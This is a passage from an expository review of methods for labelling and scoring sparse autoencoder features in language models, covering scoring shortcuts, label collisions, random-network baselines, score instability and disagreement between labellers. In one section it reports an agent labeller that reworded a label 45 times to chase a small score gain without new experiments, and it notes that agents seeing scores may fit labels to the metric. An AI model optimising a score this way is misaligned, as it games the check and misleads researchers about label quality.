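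Paulo and colleagues found that random labels did about as well as guessing on fuzzing. This is some reassurance, because a scorer that relied on the marks instead of the label would have done well even with random labels. Their tests used earlier software, though, and a scorer trained on snippets with clues might behave differently. When Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict which tokens fire, it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained with blank labels scored 0.438, which is 83% as high.

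Chen then checked whether the clues change which features look best. For 49 features, one scorer's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's snippets had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on snippets without the centre clue. The scores were higher on Neuronpedia's snippets, averaging 0.478 compared with 0.331, but the two sets also differed in length and in their mix of active and silent text. Chen concludes that the test does not show any reordering of features. The test might have missed a modest effect, because on artificial scores it began to detect reordering only when the layout of the snippets had a weight of about 0.6.

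### A test with the position clue removed

For the corrected test, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text. Half contained a strong activation at a random position, and half were random passages. Guessing the same position every time now scored at most 0.015, even when that position was chosen afterwards to maximize the score. The main scorer reached 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. Picking out the right tokens within a window accounted for 0.285 of the 0.331.

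That scorer, Jev, is a commercial product from TypeSafe AI that chooses between fixed answers instead of generating text. The paper compares it favourably with GPT-4's 2023 predictions and estimates how much money it would save, so any connection with the company would matter. Chen declares no affiliation with TypeSafe AI or funding from it, and used Jev through its public interface. TypeSafe AI doesn't disclose Jev's design or training data. This makes the comparison with GPT-4 hard to interpret, because OpenAI's test data have been public since 2023 and Jev could have been trained on them.

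The main point doesn't depend on Jev, because Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 on the corrected test with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Labels can therefore contain information about where a feature fires, and a test can measure it once the obvious clues are removed.

### One label, 101 features

An ordinary test doesn't show whether a label would fit other features equally well, even when the scorer reads the label carefully. McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. The paper examines 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The researchers used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features.

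McCann measures the problem in bits. Identifying one feature out of N equally likely ones takes log2 N bits. If several features share a label, reading it still leaves a choice between them, so the label provides:

`bits from the label = log2 N - average of log2(number of features with the same label)`

If eight features share four labels, two features to a label, identifying a feature takes 3 bits and its label provides 2 of them, or 67%. Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice between about seven features. The share of features with a unique label was much lower, at 18%.

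Pooling the features makes the figure hard to apply to a single dictionary. The "plural nouns" features came from 18 different places in the two models, so someone working with one layer's SAE would not need to tell them all apart. The sample also contained many grammar features, which made shared labels more likely. However, ten features labeled "she" came from a single layer and component, and a full dictionary has many more features to tell apart than this sample did. McCann expects features to share labels even more often when language models write them, but did not test any such labels. These labels are often longer, so exact matches could be rarer even if many labels mean nearly the same thing.

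Detection, in which the scorer predicts whether a whole snippet makes the feature fire, can't reveal a collision, where two different features share a label. McCann proves this for the simplest case, in which the two features also fire on the same test snippets and so must get the same score. In practice, the problem extends to features that fire on different snippets. If one feature fired on cancelled trains and another on cancelled concerts, the label "cancellations" would score well for both, because random text seldom mentions either.

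McCann's remedy is a discrimination score. For a feature f and a neighbour g that fires on similar text, the scorer compares a text that fires only f with one that fires only g:

`discrimination = P(scorer rates the text that fires f above the text that fires g)`

The label's score is the average over several neighbours. "Cancellations" would get about 0.5, because it fits both texts equally well, while "cancelled trains" should get close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this takes about 32 times as much compute as one detection score. McCann proposes the measure but doesn't try it on real features. Delisle and Tan come close to such a test with their harder snippets, which activated a neighbouring feature.

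### High scores for models that have learned nothing

A label can also be accurate without describing anything the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They made the copies in three ways, one of which kept the original vectors for the input tokens. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

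Features from the random copies often scored about as well as those from the trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise each time it appeared. Scores then fell close to chance, so the test could still distinguish some structure from none.

The likely reason is that a random network still receives the same vector each time a word occurs. An SAE can use what remains of that vector to build a feature for the word. One random copy had a feature whose strongest examples were all on the word "tasks", and another had one for "trainers", which fired whether the word meant sports shoes or medical training equipment. A label naming the word would be correct and easy to score.

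To measure how narrow the features were, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity. If p_i is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i in its strongest examples, the entropy is:

`H = -Σ p_i log p_i`

A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero. Average entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as would be expected if features there depend more on meaning and less on particular words, but stayed lower in the random copies. Some features of the largest trained model fired on many different tokens and still had labels that scored well, while most of the high-scoring features in the random copies fired on a single token.

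Heap and colleagues' result concerns average scores, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what random networks contain. A feature for "tasks" and a feature for bugs in several programming languages get the same score if their labels predict equally well. Anyone who wants to show that an SAE has found features like the one for bugs needs to compare it with an SAE for a random network, or measure more than the score.

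### The same feature with a different sample

Researchers also use scores to argue that one SAE design is easier to interpret than another. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether such comparisons are stable. They labelled and scored about 250 features from each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger open model, while changing one part of the process at a time: the text collection, the random draw of snippets, the labeller or the wording of the label.

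They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

`ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)`

The second variance is how much a single feature's score moves when the process changes. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. The estimate can fall slightly below zero. These are the results for Pythia-160M on three of their tests:

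| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of snippets | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Labeller | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a label changed its score little except on fuzzing, but drawing different snippets from the same collection changed it a lot. On simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features from two draws overlapped about as much as two random lists would. The labels stayed similar in meaning across draws, so comparing them would not have revealed this instability.

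These changes affected scores more than the SAE's design did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the design for less than 7%. Design mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% of the variance and the text collection for 50%.

A change of text collection may have a real effect, since a feature for programming code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. But the top features also differed between two collections of general web text, which is harder to explain as a real effect and is probably sampling error. Much of this error cancels out in an average over 250 features, and average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections. Sampling error is therefore a bigger problem for someone picking the ten best-scoring features for a steering experiment than for someone comparing two large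 averages.

The near-zero figures may not hold for every procedure. When Chen kept each label fixed and split the test snippets in half, the halves ranked 49 features in much the same order, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.89. The two studies used different features, labels and scorers, so it is unclear why their results differ. Van der Ben and colleagues also used only one scorer and one layer per model, and describe their variance estimates as approximate.

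### Bad labels and bad features

A low score doesn't explain itself. The labeller may have described a good feature badly, or the feature may respond to so many things that no short label would fit. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate these cases with four measures:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Clarity | If a language model writes texts from the label, do they activate the feature more than random texts do? |
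| Responsiveness | Among existing texts, do those that fit the label activate the feature more than those that don't? |
| Purity | Do the strongest activations occur only on texts that fit the label? |
| Faithfulness | Does steering with the feature make the model write more text that fits the label? |

Clarity and responsiveness are each scored as |2A − 1|, where A is the AUROC of the feature's activations for telling texts that fit the label from texts that don't. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because of the absolute value, a feature can also score well by firing less on text that fits the label. The deception feature from *Among Us* with an AUROC of 0.182 would score 0.64.

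Purity ranks the texts by activation and averages the share of fitting texts found down to each fitting one. If the first, second and fourth of four texts fit, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, so purity is 0.92. Faithfulness compares the share of fitting outputs at the most effective steering strength, R_max, with the share when the feature is set to zero, R_0:

`faithfulness = max(R_max - R_0, 0) / (1 - R_0)`

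Comparing the measures helps show whether a poor score comes from the label or the feature. One feature was labeled "belt" but fired on the expression "under someone's belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that activated it did involve belts in some sense. Its clarity was low because most new sentences about belts did not activate it, so the feature was fine but the label was too broad. Another feature's label captured its main concept, but its purity was low because it also responded strongly to other things. The distinction between label and feature problems isn't absolute, because FADE accepts a feature with several unrelated meanings if the label lists them all.

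Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 random features at a time, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. For Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they compared Neuronpedia's labels with their own:

| Labels and dictionary size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia, 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
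| Puri and colleagues, 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues, 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Better labels raised the first three measures on the same dictionaries, so Neuronpedia's labels were at least part of the problem. The improvement may be partly circular, because Puri and colleagues had used FADE to improve their labelling prompts. Features in the larger dictionary scored lower with both sets of labels. Puri and colleagues suggest this is because its features represent finer distinctions, which are harder to put into words.

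SAE features also had lower clarity than ordinary neurons in the same model (0.57 compared with 0.67) but higher purity (0.69 compared with 0.61). A group of SAE features had low clarity but reasonably good responsiveness and purity, like the "belt" feature. Many labels apparently describe the right area but are not precise enough for text generated from them to activate the feature.

High simulation scores did not guarantee good results on the other measures. Among neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with labels from an earlier project, the 10% with the best simulation scores were only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

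FADE has some of the weaknesses of the tests it is supposed to improve on. When van der Ben and colleagues included purity in their study, the random draw of snippets accounted for over 60% of the variance in purity scores in both models. FADE's measures also rely on a language model's judgement of what fits a label, and faithfulness doesn't measure whether the steered text still makes sense.

### What to compare a score with

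Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a label. On the same snippets, the scorer must beat the best rule that ignores the label, and shuffling the labels must bring its score down to that rule's level or below. Shuffling is the more direct check on whether the scorer read the label. The first condition can reject a good scorer because of bad snippets. A scorer that ignores the marks and reads every label carefully could still score 0.84 on snippets where a rule that ignores the label scores 0.98. In that case, the test needs new snippets before anyone blames the label or the scorer.

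A score that meets both conditions supports the claim that the label helps to predict where the feature fires. Other claims need further comparisons:

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The label distinguishes this feature from others | Text that fires its nearest neighbours |
| The feature depends on what the model learned | Features from an SAE trained on a random copy of the model |
| One SAE design is easier to interpret than another | Repeated draws of snippets from more than one text collection |
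| This feature is among the best in the dictionary | Its rank on a new draw of snippets |

For the last two, van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the random draw first, because it takes the least effort and often changes the scores most. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the overlap between the lists of top features is less than twice what chance would produce.

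## Disagreement over what a feature means

A fair test of a feature's labels can rule out a bad one and still leave several good ones. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looked up the features that fire on the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, using an SAE that Bricken and colleagues had trained. They had labelled one of these features "Physical/human-body-related verbs". Its automatic label referred to words for physical actions and states that involve force or effort. Grindrod read the strongest examples, such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and thought the feature fired on verbs that apply to a part of the body. The automatic label looks the weakest, because flaring nostrils takes little effort, but it is hard to say which of the other two is right.

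### One set of examples, several labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the example of a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which they say captures mathematics. Another labeller might call it "calculus terms", treating "algebra" as a stray example, and a third might call it "school subjects". New text could decide between them, because the labels predict different things:

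| New text | Mathematics | Calculus terms | School subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| the limit as x approaches zero | fires | fires | silent |
| 91 is not a prime number | fires | silent | silent |
| chemistry homework is due on Friday | silent | silent | fires |
| banks that trade in derivatives | silent | silent | silent |

If the feature fires on the last text, all three labels are incomplete, and the feature may be responding to the word "derivative" regardless of what it means.

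Looking at more text can't settle every disagreement. Suppose the feature fires on nearly all mathematical text and about a third of physics text. "Mathematics" leaves out the physics, while "mathematics and some physics" is more accurate but harder to use. Which label is better depends on how much it can leave out for the reader's purpose. In the London borough study, a single rater had to make this kind of decision about labels that mentioned Richard Feynman.

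A labeller also chooses between form and meaning. A feature that fires on "growing", "walking" and "singing" could represent words ending in "-ing", present participles or actions in progress. The word "ceiling" would test the first reading, but much less text would distinguish the other two. Labellers may also word the same interpretation differently. "Present participles" and "the -ing form of verbs" describe the same text, so no experiment could show that one is more accurate, but someone searching a list of labels for one phrase would miss features labelled with the other.

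Labels are subjective in the limited sense that, after all the tests, some still predict the feature about equally well, and the labeller chooses between them according to purpose and vocabulary. The researchers who wrote the 722 labels that McCann studied seem to have known this. They added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of the notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except". Their notes on features labelled "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific writing and text in several languages, so they had seen narrower patterns but still chose the general name.

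A wrong label differs from a disputed one because it leads to predictions that fail. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as third-person singular verbs. The feature fired on the word "Hates" in film titles, which fitted the label, but new text written to match the label did not activate it.

Another of the paper's examples is harder to classify. Neuronpedia's label for the feature was about web development instructions, and the new one was about the programming language Dart. Text written from the old label again produced no activation. The old label is therefore wrong as a prediction of when the feature fires, but merely too broad as a catalogue heading, since people do use Dart for web development. Both examples come from a paper presenting a rival labelling method, so they don't show how common such errors are.

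### Agreement as a substitute for an answer key

No feature comes with a correct label to check against, so Kim and colleagues borrow a method from qualitative research, where people sort material such as interview passages into categories. That sorting has no correct answers either, so researchers have several people, called coders, sort the same passages independently. If the coders agree, the categories probably don't depend on one person's reading.

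Some agreement happens by chance, and a common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

`kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)`

Two coders who each accept half of the passages at random will agree on about 50% of them. If they instead agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

DECODE is a visual tool that treats language models as coders. Kim and colleagues tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each labeled every feature. Each label had a fuzzing score, a detection score and a score from a small model that compares the label with the text.

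To measure agreement, the software splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each labeller's phrases share a total weight of 1. A group counts in full if all three labellers contributed to it, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The consensus score is the sum of the groups' weighted contributions, divided by three:

`consensus = (1/3) × sum over groups of ((labellers in group - 1) / 2 × total weight of its phrases)`

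In an invented example, one labeller writes "mathematical terms, often in textbooks", which counts as two phrases with a weight of ½ each. Another writes "mathematics vocabulary", and a third writes "school subjects". The two phrases about mathematics form a group with a weight of 1.5, half the total weight, which gives a consensus of 0.25. If all three had written only about mathematics, the consensus would be 1.

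This measure probably misses some of the disagreement described above. If the software groups "mathematics" and "calculus terms" together because they are similar, the measure counts the two labels as agreeing, even though one is broader than the other.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability then used the tool to put every feature into one of five categories:

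| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels describe what the feature's examples share |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic, field or tone |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept with no clear boundary between them |

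Kim and colleagues blame the labeller for missed syntax and missed context, and the SAE for noisy activation and incoherent splitting. The experts worked in three stages:

1. They compared pairs of features with similar directions and looked for incoherent splits.
2. They read 20 snippets for each remaining feature they inspected, sampled evenly from the four quarters of its range of strengths, and judged whether the labels fitted.
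3. If the labels did not fit, they decided what had gone wrong.

Nobody could do this by hand for the whole dictionary. Each expert spent about two hours and put between 85 and 106 features into a final category, well under 1% of the total. A classifier learned from these decisions and categorised the rest. The table gives the final counts, with the expert's own decisions in brackets:

| Expert | Well explained | Missed syntax | Missed context | Noisy activation | Incoherent splitting |
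|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,403 (41) | 70 (3) | 731 (2) | 7,123 (16) | 57 (26) |
| 2 | 7,567 (40) | 1,187 (6) | 243 (3) | 7,369 (20) | 18 (16) |
| 3 | 7,319 (61) | 820 (4) | 590 (2) | 7,613 (25) | 42 (14) |

For all three experts, roughly half the features counted as well explained and most of the rest as noisy. But the highest count for missed syntax was 17 times the lowest. Much of that difference may come from the classifiers rather than the experts, because the classifiers had only three to six examples of this category to learn from.

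Kappa for the experts' judgements ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 between pairs, which Kim and colleagues call moderate to substantial agreement. Only 33 of the features had hand judgements from more than one expert, so these figures are rough. The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be, with one seeing a loose pattern that fitted the label where another saw noise.

To check the categories, one of the paper's authors spent about eight hours on the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 categorised them too, and the author read its reasons before making a final choice. Kim and colleagues compared everyone with this reference set, using an F1 score averaged over the five categories so that rare ones counted equally:

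| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic score thresholds, no experts | 0.36 |
| Each expert's full results | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Each expert's own decisions only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifiers' decisions only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

Kim and colleagues note that these 233 features are unusually hard because the software picked many of them for their ambiguity, but the classifiers' results are still too poor to support the counts for the rarer categories. The broad finding that many features are noisy is safer. The automatic thresholds classified 58% of the features labeled noisy in the reference set as well-explained. The reference set is also one author's interpretation, as the paper says, so 0.62 measures agreement with that author.

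People can disagree over some categories even when the evidence is clear. One feature fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while another fired only on "state". An expert called this an incoherent split, because the first feature covered words starting with "sta" except "state". But a separate feature for "state" is hardly arbitrary, since it is a common word with its own meanings. The first feature's failure to fire on "state" is the odd part, and it looks like the absorption that Chanin and colleagues described.

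### When agreement is misleading

Kim and colleagues warn that labellers may agree because they share a bias. Their three models probably learned from much of the same text, and all had to infer a pattern from a few examples. If all three tend to describe topics and overlook spelling, they will agree on a topic when the real pattern is a spelling. Kim and colleagues therefore use the three scores as a separate check. But Llama wrote one of the labels and was also the scorer for two of the tests, so the check isn't fully independent.

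Disagreement between labels can also mislead. Kim and colleagues generated Llama's labels from their own sample of snippets but took the other two sets of labels from Neuronpedia, which had used different inputs. Two models could therefore describe the same feature differently because they were given different text.

Similar labels can get different scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found this both when they redrew the snippets and when they changed the labeller. When they replaced Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini, average detection scores stayed similar, but the two models' labels gave different lists of the most interpretable features.

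People's judgments can also become less independent if they read the consensus first. One expert saw the shared phrase "missing" for a feature, looked for it in the examples, found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed two other decisions in this way, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring. The two experts who read the examples first made no such reversals.

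How much judges agree also depends on what they have to decide. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests an agent that interprets features from both the text that activates them and their effect on the output. Two people independently rated its interpretations of 40 features. For 92.5% of the features, they agreed on whether the interpretation was good enough (kappa = 0.83). They agreed less often on what kind of relation it involved (70%, kappa = 0.58).

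The gap between people and language models can be wider. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists judged whether 723 candidate features were valid and settled their differences by discussion. They accepted 138, while a large Qwen model accepted 286, including 103 of the psychologists' choices. The paper emphasises that the model found 75% of the features the experts accepted, but the experts rejected 64% of those the model accepted. These numbers give a kappa of only about 0.31.

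### Careful human labels with low scores

If people see things that models miss, their labels ought to predict a feature better. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this in the LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents*. They began with delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They wanted a label to cover most of a feature's activations, stay within one or two short sentences, survive attempts to break it, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output. By these criteria, 19 of the 50 labels failed:

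| Problem | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A label made of long lists of words, which missed that the feature also fired at paragraph breaks |
| Described the input when the feature was about the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates a next word about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for what 14 could say about dates and times in event announcements |

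Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these problems. It could sample text across the range of strengths, write sentences that should or should not activate the feature, steer the model, and score and revise its labels. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 and cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. They also had human experts write labels after testing prompts and steering on Neuronpedia. Average scores on 27 features were:

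| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Text comparison | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| The agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary exaggerates how far the experts trailed the agent and delphi, because it compares the experts' 58% score on the detection test with the other two's averages over all three tests. The experts' average was 14 to 16 points below those of the agent and delphi. The experts had the best label for one feature, and the agent and delphi for 13 each.

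The agent fixed some of delphi's mistakes, such as a label that linked a television feature to the word "on". But it often found a good label and then replaced it with a worse one while trying to raise the score. In one run, it reworded a label 45 times, trying to gain two percentage points, without running any new experiments. It rarely used steering, which does not improve detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script beat both the agent and delphi by trying several kinds of label and keeping the one with the highest score.

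The low human scores could mean that the experts wrote worse labels, or that the scoring favours the kind of label machines write. One case points strongly to the scoring. Delphi labelled a feature as the phrase "so far", and that label scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any snippet containing "so far" fits both labels. If applied correctly, the expert's label could therefore lose points only on snippets that contained "thus far" or "to date" but where the feature was inactive, and these must be rare. The scorer apparently had trouble applying the longer label.

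The text-comparison scores are consistent with this. That test doesn't require a language model to apply the label as a rule, and the experts' labels scored within two points of the others. The test may also be too coarse to show a difference in quality. For the feature about applications, the expert described what the feature makes the model write next, and that label scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for delphi's. Detection tests when a feature fires, so it was bound to undervalue the expert's label.

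Other cases are less favourable to the experts. One expert wrote that a feature fired on grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The label scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, although the post describes it as accurate in manual tests. An expert who tests a label with invented sentences may misjudge when the feature fires in ordinary text. Parkhamchuk and Payne also judged the human labels better by their own criteria, and the post reports no independent test of whether readers find them more useful.

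The tests don't penalise every human label either, since the person who labelled features for Paulo and colleagues scored about as well as the language models. This suggests that short labels that work as a simple rule score better, whoever writes them. A direct check would be to shorten the experts' labels without changing their content, then have both people and models predict activations from each version.

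Parkhamchuk and Payne also see weak evidence that some features are harder to label well, whatever the method. The best label averaged 91.6% across the three tests for features where one token accounted for at least half of the total activation, but 76.7% where no token accounted for more than a tenth. Each group had only five features. They estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effect on the model's output than by the input that activates them. If the same is true of the SAE in DECODE, some of the features its experts called noisy may have a clear effect that 20 snippets of input would not reveal. Kim and colleagues accept that such features may need their own category.

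Other researchers are more hopeful about agents. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports better labels for Gemma 2 models than one-pass labelling produces. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* proposes that some features seem uninterpretable only because labellers get a single attempt. But if an agent can see the score while it works, a higher score may just mean that it has learned to write labels that suit the scoring method.

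### Judging features without naming them

One way to avoid these arguments is to judge features without labeling them. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if they can't describe the difference.

In their main test, a judge looks for the odd one out among five snippets of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, with strengths from the same tenth of its range, and the fifth is an intruder that activates other features but not this one. Guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time. The four activating snippets have marks on their active tokens, and the intruder has marks on random tokens. The intruder has as many marks as the activating snippets have on average, rounded down, which reduces one of the shortcuts that Chen found in fuzzing tests.

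Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges for 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and about one in seven scored under 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83. In a smaller trial with 40 features, the two researchers' scores correlated at 0.87, although each feature had only three to five rounds.

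Two colleagues who knew the method agreed fairly well about which features have a recognisable pattern, but people from other fields might agree less. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, so a weak judge can make a clear feature look meaningless.

A variation of the game tests whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. All five snippets activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation range. If the feature were only on or off, the judge could only guess, and would be right 20% of the time. With four snippets from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. With four from the weakest tenth and one from the strongest, it succeeded only about 13% of the time. Perhaps the single strong example looks like the most typical of the group, so the judge picks another. Strong and weak activations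 often look different, which is one reason a label based on either can seem wrong to someone looking at the other.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper test without a large language model. A small model turns each snippet into a vector and measures whether a new snippet is more similar to its own group, activating or silent, than to the other:

`margin = average similarity to own group - average similarity to the other group`

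The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores in the intruder game. To reach this correlation, Paulo and Belrose had to train the small model further on features whose labels had scored well on fuzzing and detection, so labels still influenced a test that was meant to work without them.

Ordinary fuzzing, which uses labels, correlated at 0.77 with the human intruder scores, and detection correlated at 0.48. If the aim is only to rank features by clarity, fuzzing does about as well as the new tests on these SAEs, and the main advantage of dropping labels is fewer choices about prompts and examples.

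The intruder game measures whether a feature has a pattern but doesn't identify the pattern. Given four snippets about integrals and algebra and one about football, a judge would find the intruder without having to decide whether the feature means "mathematics", "calculus terms" or "school subjects". An intruder about chemistry homework would test that choice, but the method draws its intruders from text for other features in general. People still need a verbal label for a feature to search a dictionary for a concept or tell someone else what the feature does.

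### Meaning from neighbouring features

Paulo and Belrose keep the idea that each feature has its own pattern. In a paper on holism, Grindrod questions whether a feature has its meaning independently of other features. In the philosophy of language, holism is the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together in activation space.

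SAE features appear to support a rival view, on which a word's meaning is made up of basic parts. "King" might be a sum of features for masculine, royal and leader, much as an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding directions. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and argues against it:

- Rebuilding an activation from parts doesn't prove that the parts have meanings. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet and cut the sheets into ten columns, the same columns could help to rebuild many words, but they would not be units of meaning.
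- Some meanings don't divide cleanly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what would be left of "red" without "coloured". An SAE adds the problem of degree, since it is unclear what "king" would mean with half as much "royal".
- Actual features don't look like basic parts. A random sample from Gemma Scope included video compression standards, pilot credentials and roofing materials. A dictionary with tens of millions of features has more entries than a language has common words.

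Grindrod concludes that features and words belong to one network, in which each gets its meaning from its closeness to the others. This is weaker than the claim that a feature means something only in combination with the other features active at the same time. That claim would be hard to defend, because steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature alone was enough to make Claude talk about the bridge.

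The paper's actual claim fits that result better. Steering with a feature changes which words the model writes, so the effect of steering depends on how the feature's direction relates to those words. EleutherAI's feature for female pronouns made little sense until the labeller saw which words the feature promoted.

Grindrod's network needs separate items to connect, a condition that other evidence puts in doubt. Activation space is continuous, so another direction always lies between any two. Grindrod answers that the directions in between usually mean nothing, and that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. Grindrod allows for partial exceptions, such as "tall", which has no sharp boundary. But Meng and colleagues got "love of coffee" by adding two directions, which suggests that some directions in between have meaning, though the case was hand-picked.

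If a feature's meaning depends on its neighbours in the dictionary, retraining the SAE with a new random seed could change that meaning, because many of the neighbours would be different. In earlier work on words, Grindrod and others argued that two spaces represent the same meaning to the extent that a word has the same nearest neighbours in both. Researchers could apply this to SAEs by checking whether features that appear in two dictionaries also have matching words and features around them. The paper is a philosophical argument and includes no such experiment.

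A good label for a feature depends on what else is in the dictionary. "Mathematics" may be enough if only one feature covers the subject. If neighbouring features fire on geometry and arithmetic, "calculus and algebra" would be more useful, even if the first feature's own examples stayed the same. It would also do better on McCann's proposed test of whether a label separates a feature from its neighbours. Two people looking at the same neighbours could still disagree about whether to call the feature "calculus and algebra" or "university mathematics".

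## Feature labels used as hypotheses about a collection of texts

Missing features and disputed labels do more harm in some uses of the dictionary than in others. *Position*, the paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, makes the strongest case for tolerating both. It argues that SAEs are good at finding patterns nobody listed in advance, even if other methods work better once the concept is known. Its main example is HypotheSAEs, a method that searches for features that predict an outcome, such as which headlines people click on, and turns their labels into hypotheses.

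### Known and unknown concepts

A company that wants to block requests for help with crimes already knows which concept it needs to detect, so a dictionary without a feature for such requests is useless to it. Missing features matter less to a researcher who wants to know why some headlines get more clicks than others. If 100 concepts affect clicks and the dictionary has features for 60 of them, the researcher can still learn about those 60.

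"Unknown" here means only that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept will answer the question. For example, surprise is a familiar idea, but an editor may not know that it predicts clicks.

*Position* sorts earlier results by whether the concepts were known in advance, and finds that the negative results involve known concepts while the positive ones involve unknown concepts. In a benchmark by Wu and others, for example, four simpler methods detected 500 chosen concepts better than SAE features did, and prompting or fine-tuning steered the model better. Among the positive results, Lindsey and others used a close relative of SAEs to study a model that wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggests that it had planned the ending. Further experiments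 confirmed this, and the researchers had not needed to think of rabbits in advance.

The paper gives two reasons for the difference. First, an SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, and usually contain less. A classifier trained directly on activations therefore has an advantage. Second, a detector relies on the feature itself, whereas a researcher who has found a promising label can set the feature aside and check the texts for the concept directly. An unreliable feature may produce a bad hypothesis, but this check can reject it.

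The same five people wrote *Position* and developed HypotheSAEs, so the method's success isn't independent support for the argument.

### From a collection to a list of hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with a collection of texts and an outcome for each. They then proceed as follows:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train a TopK SAE on these vectors. Each vector stands for a whole text, so a feature fires on a headline or a speech instead of a token.
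2. A regression picks the features that best predict the outcome.
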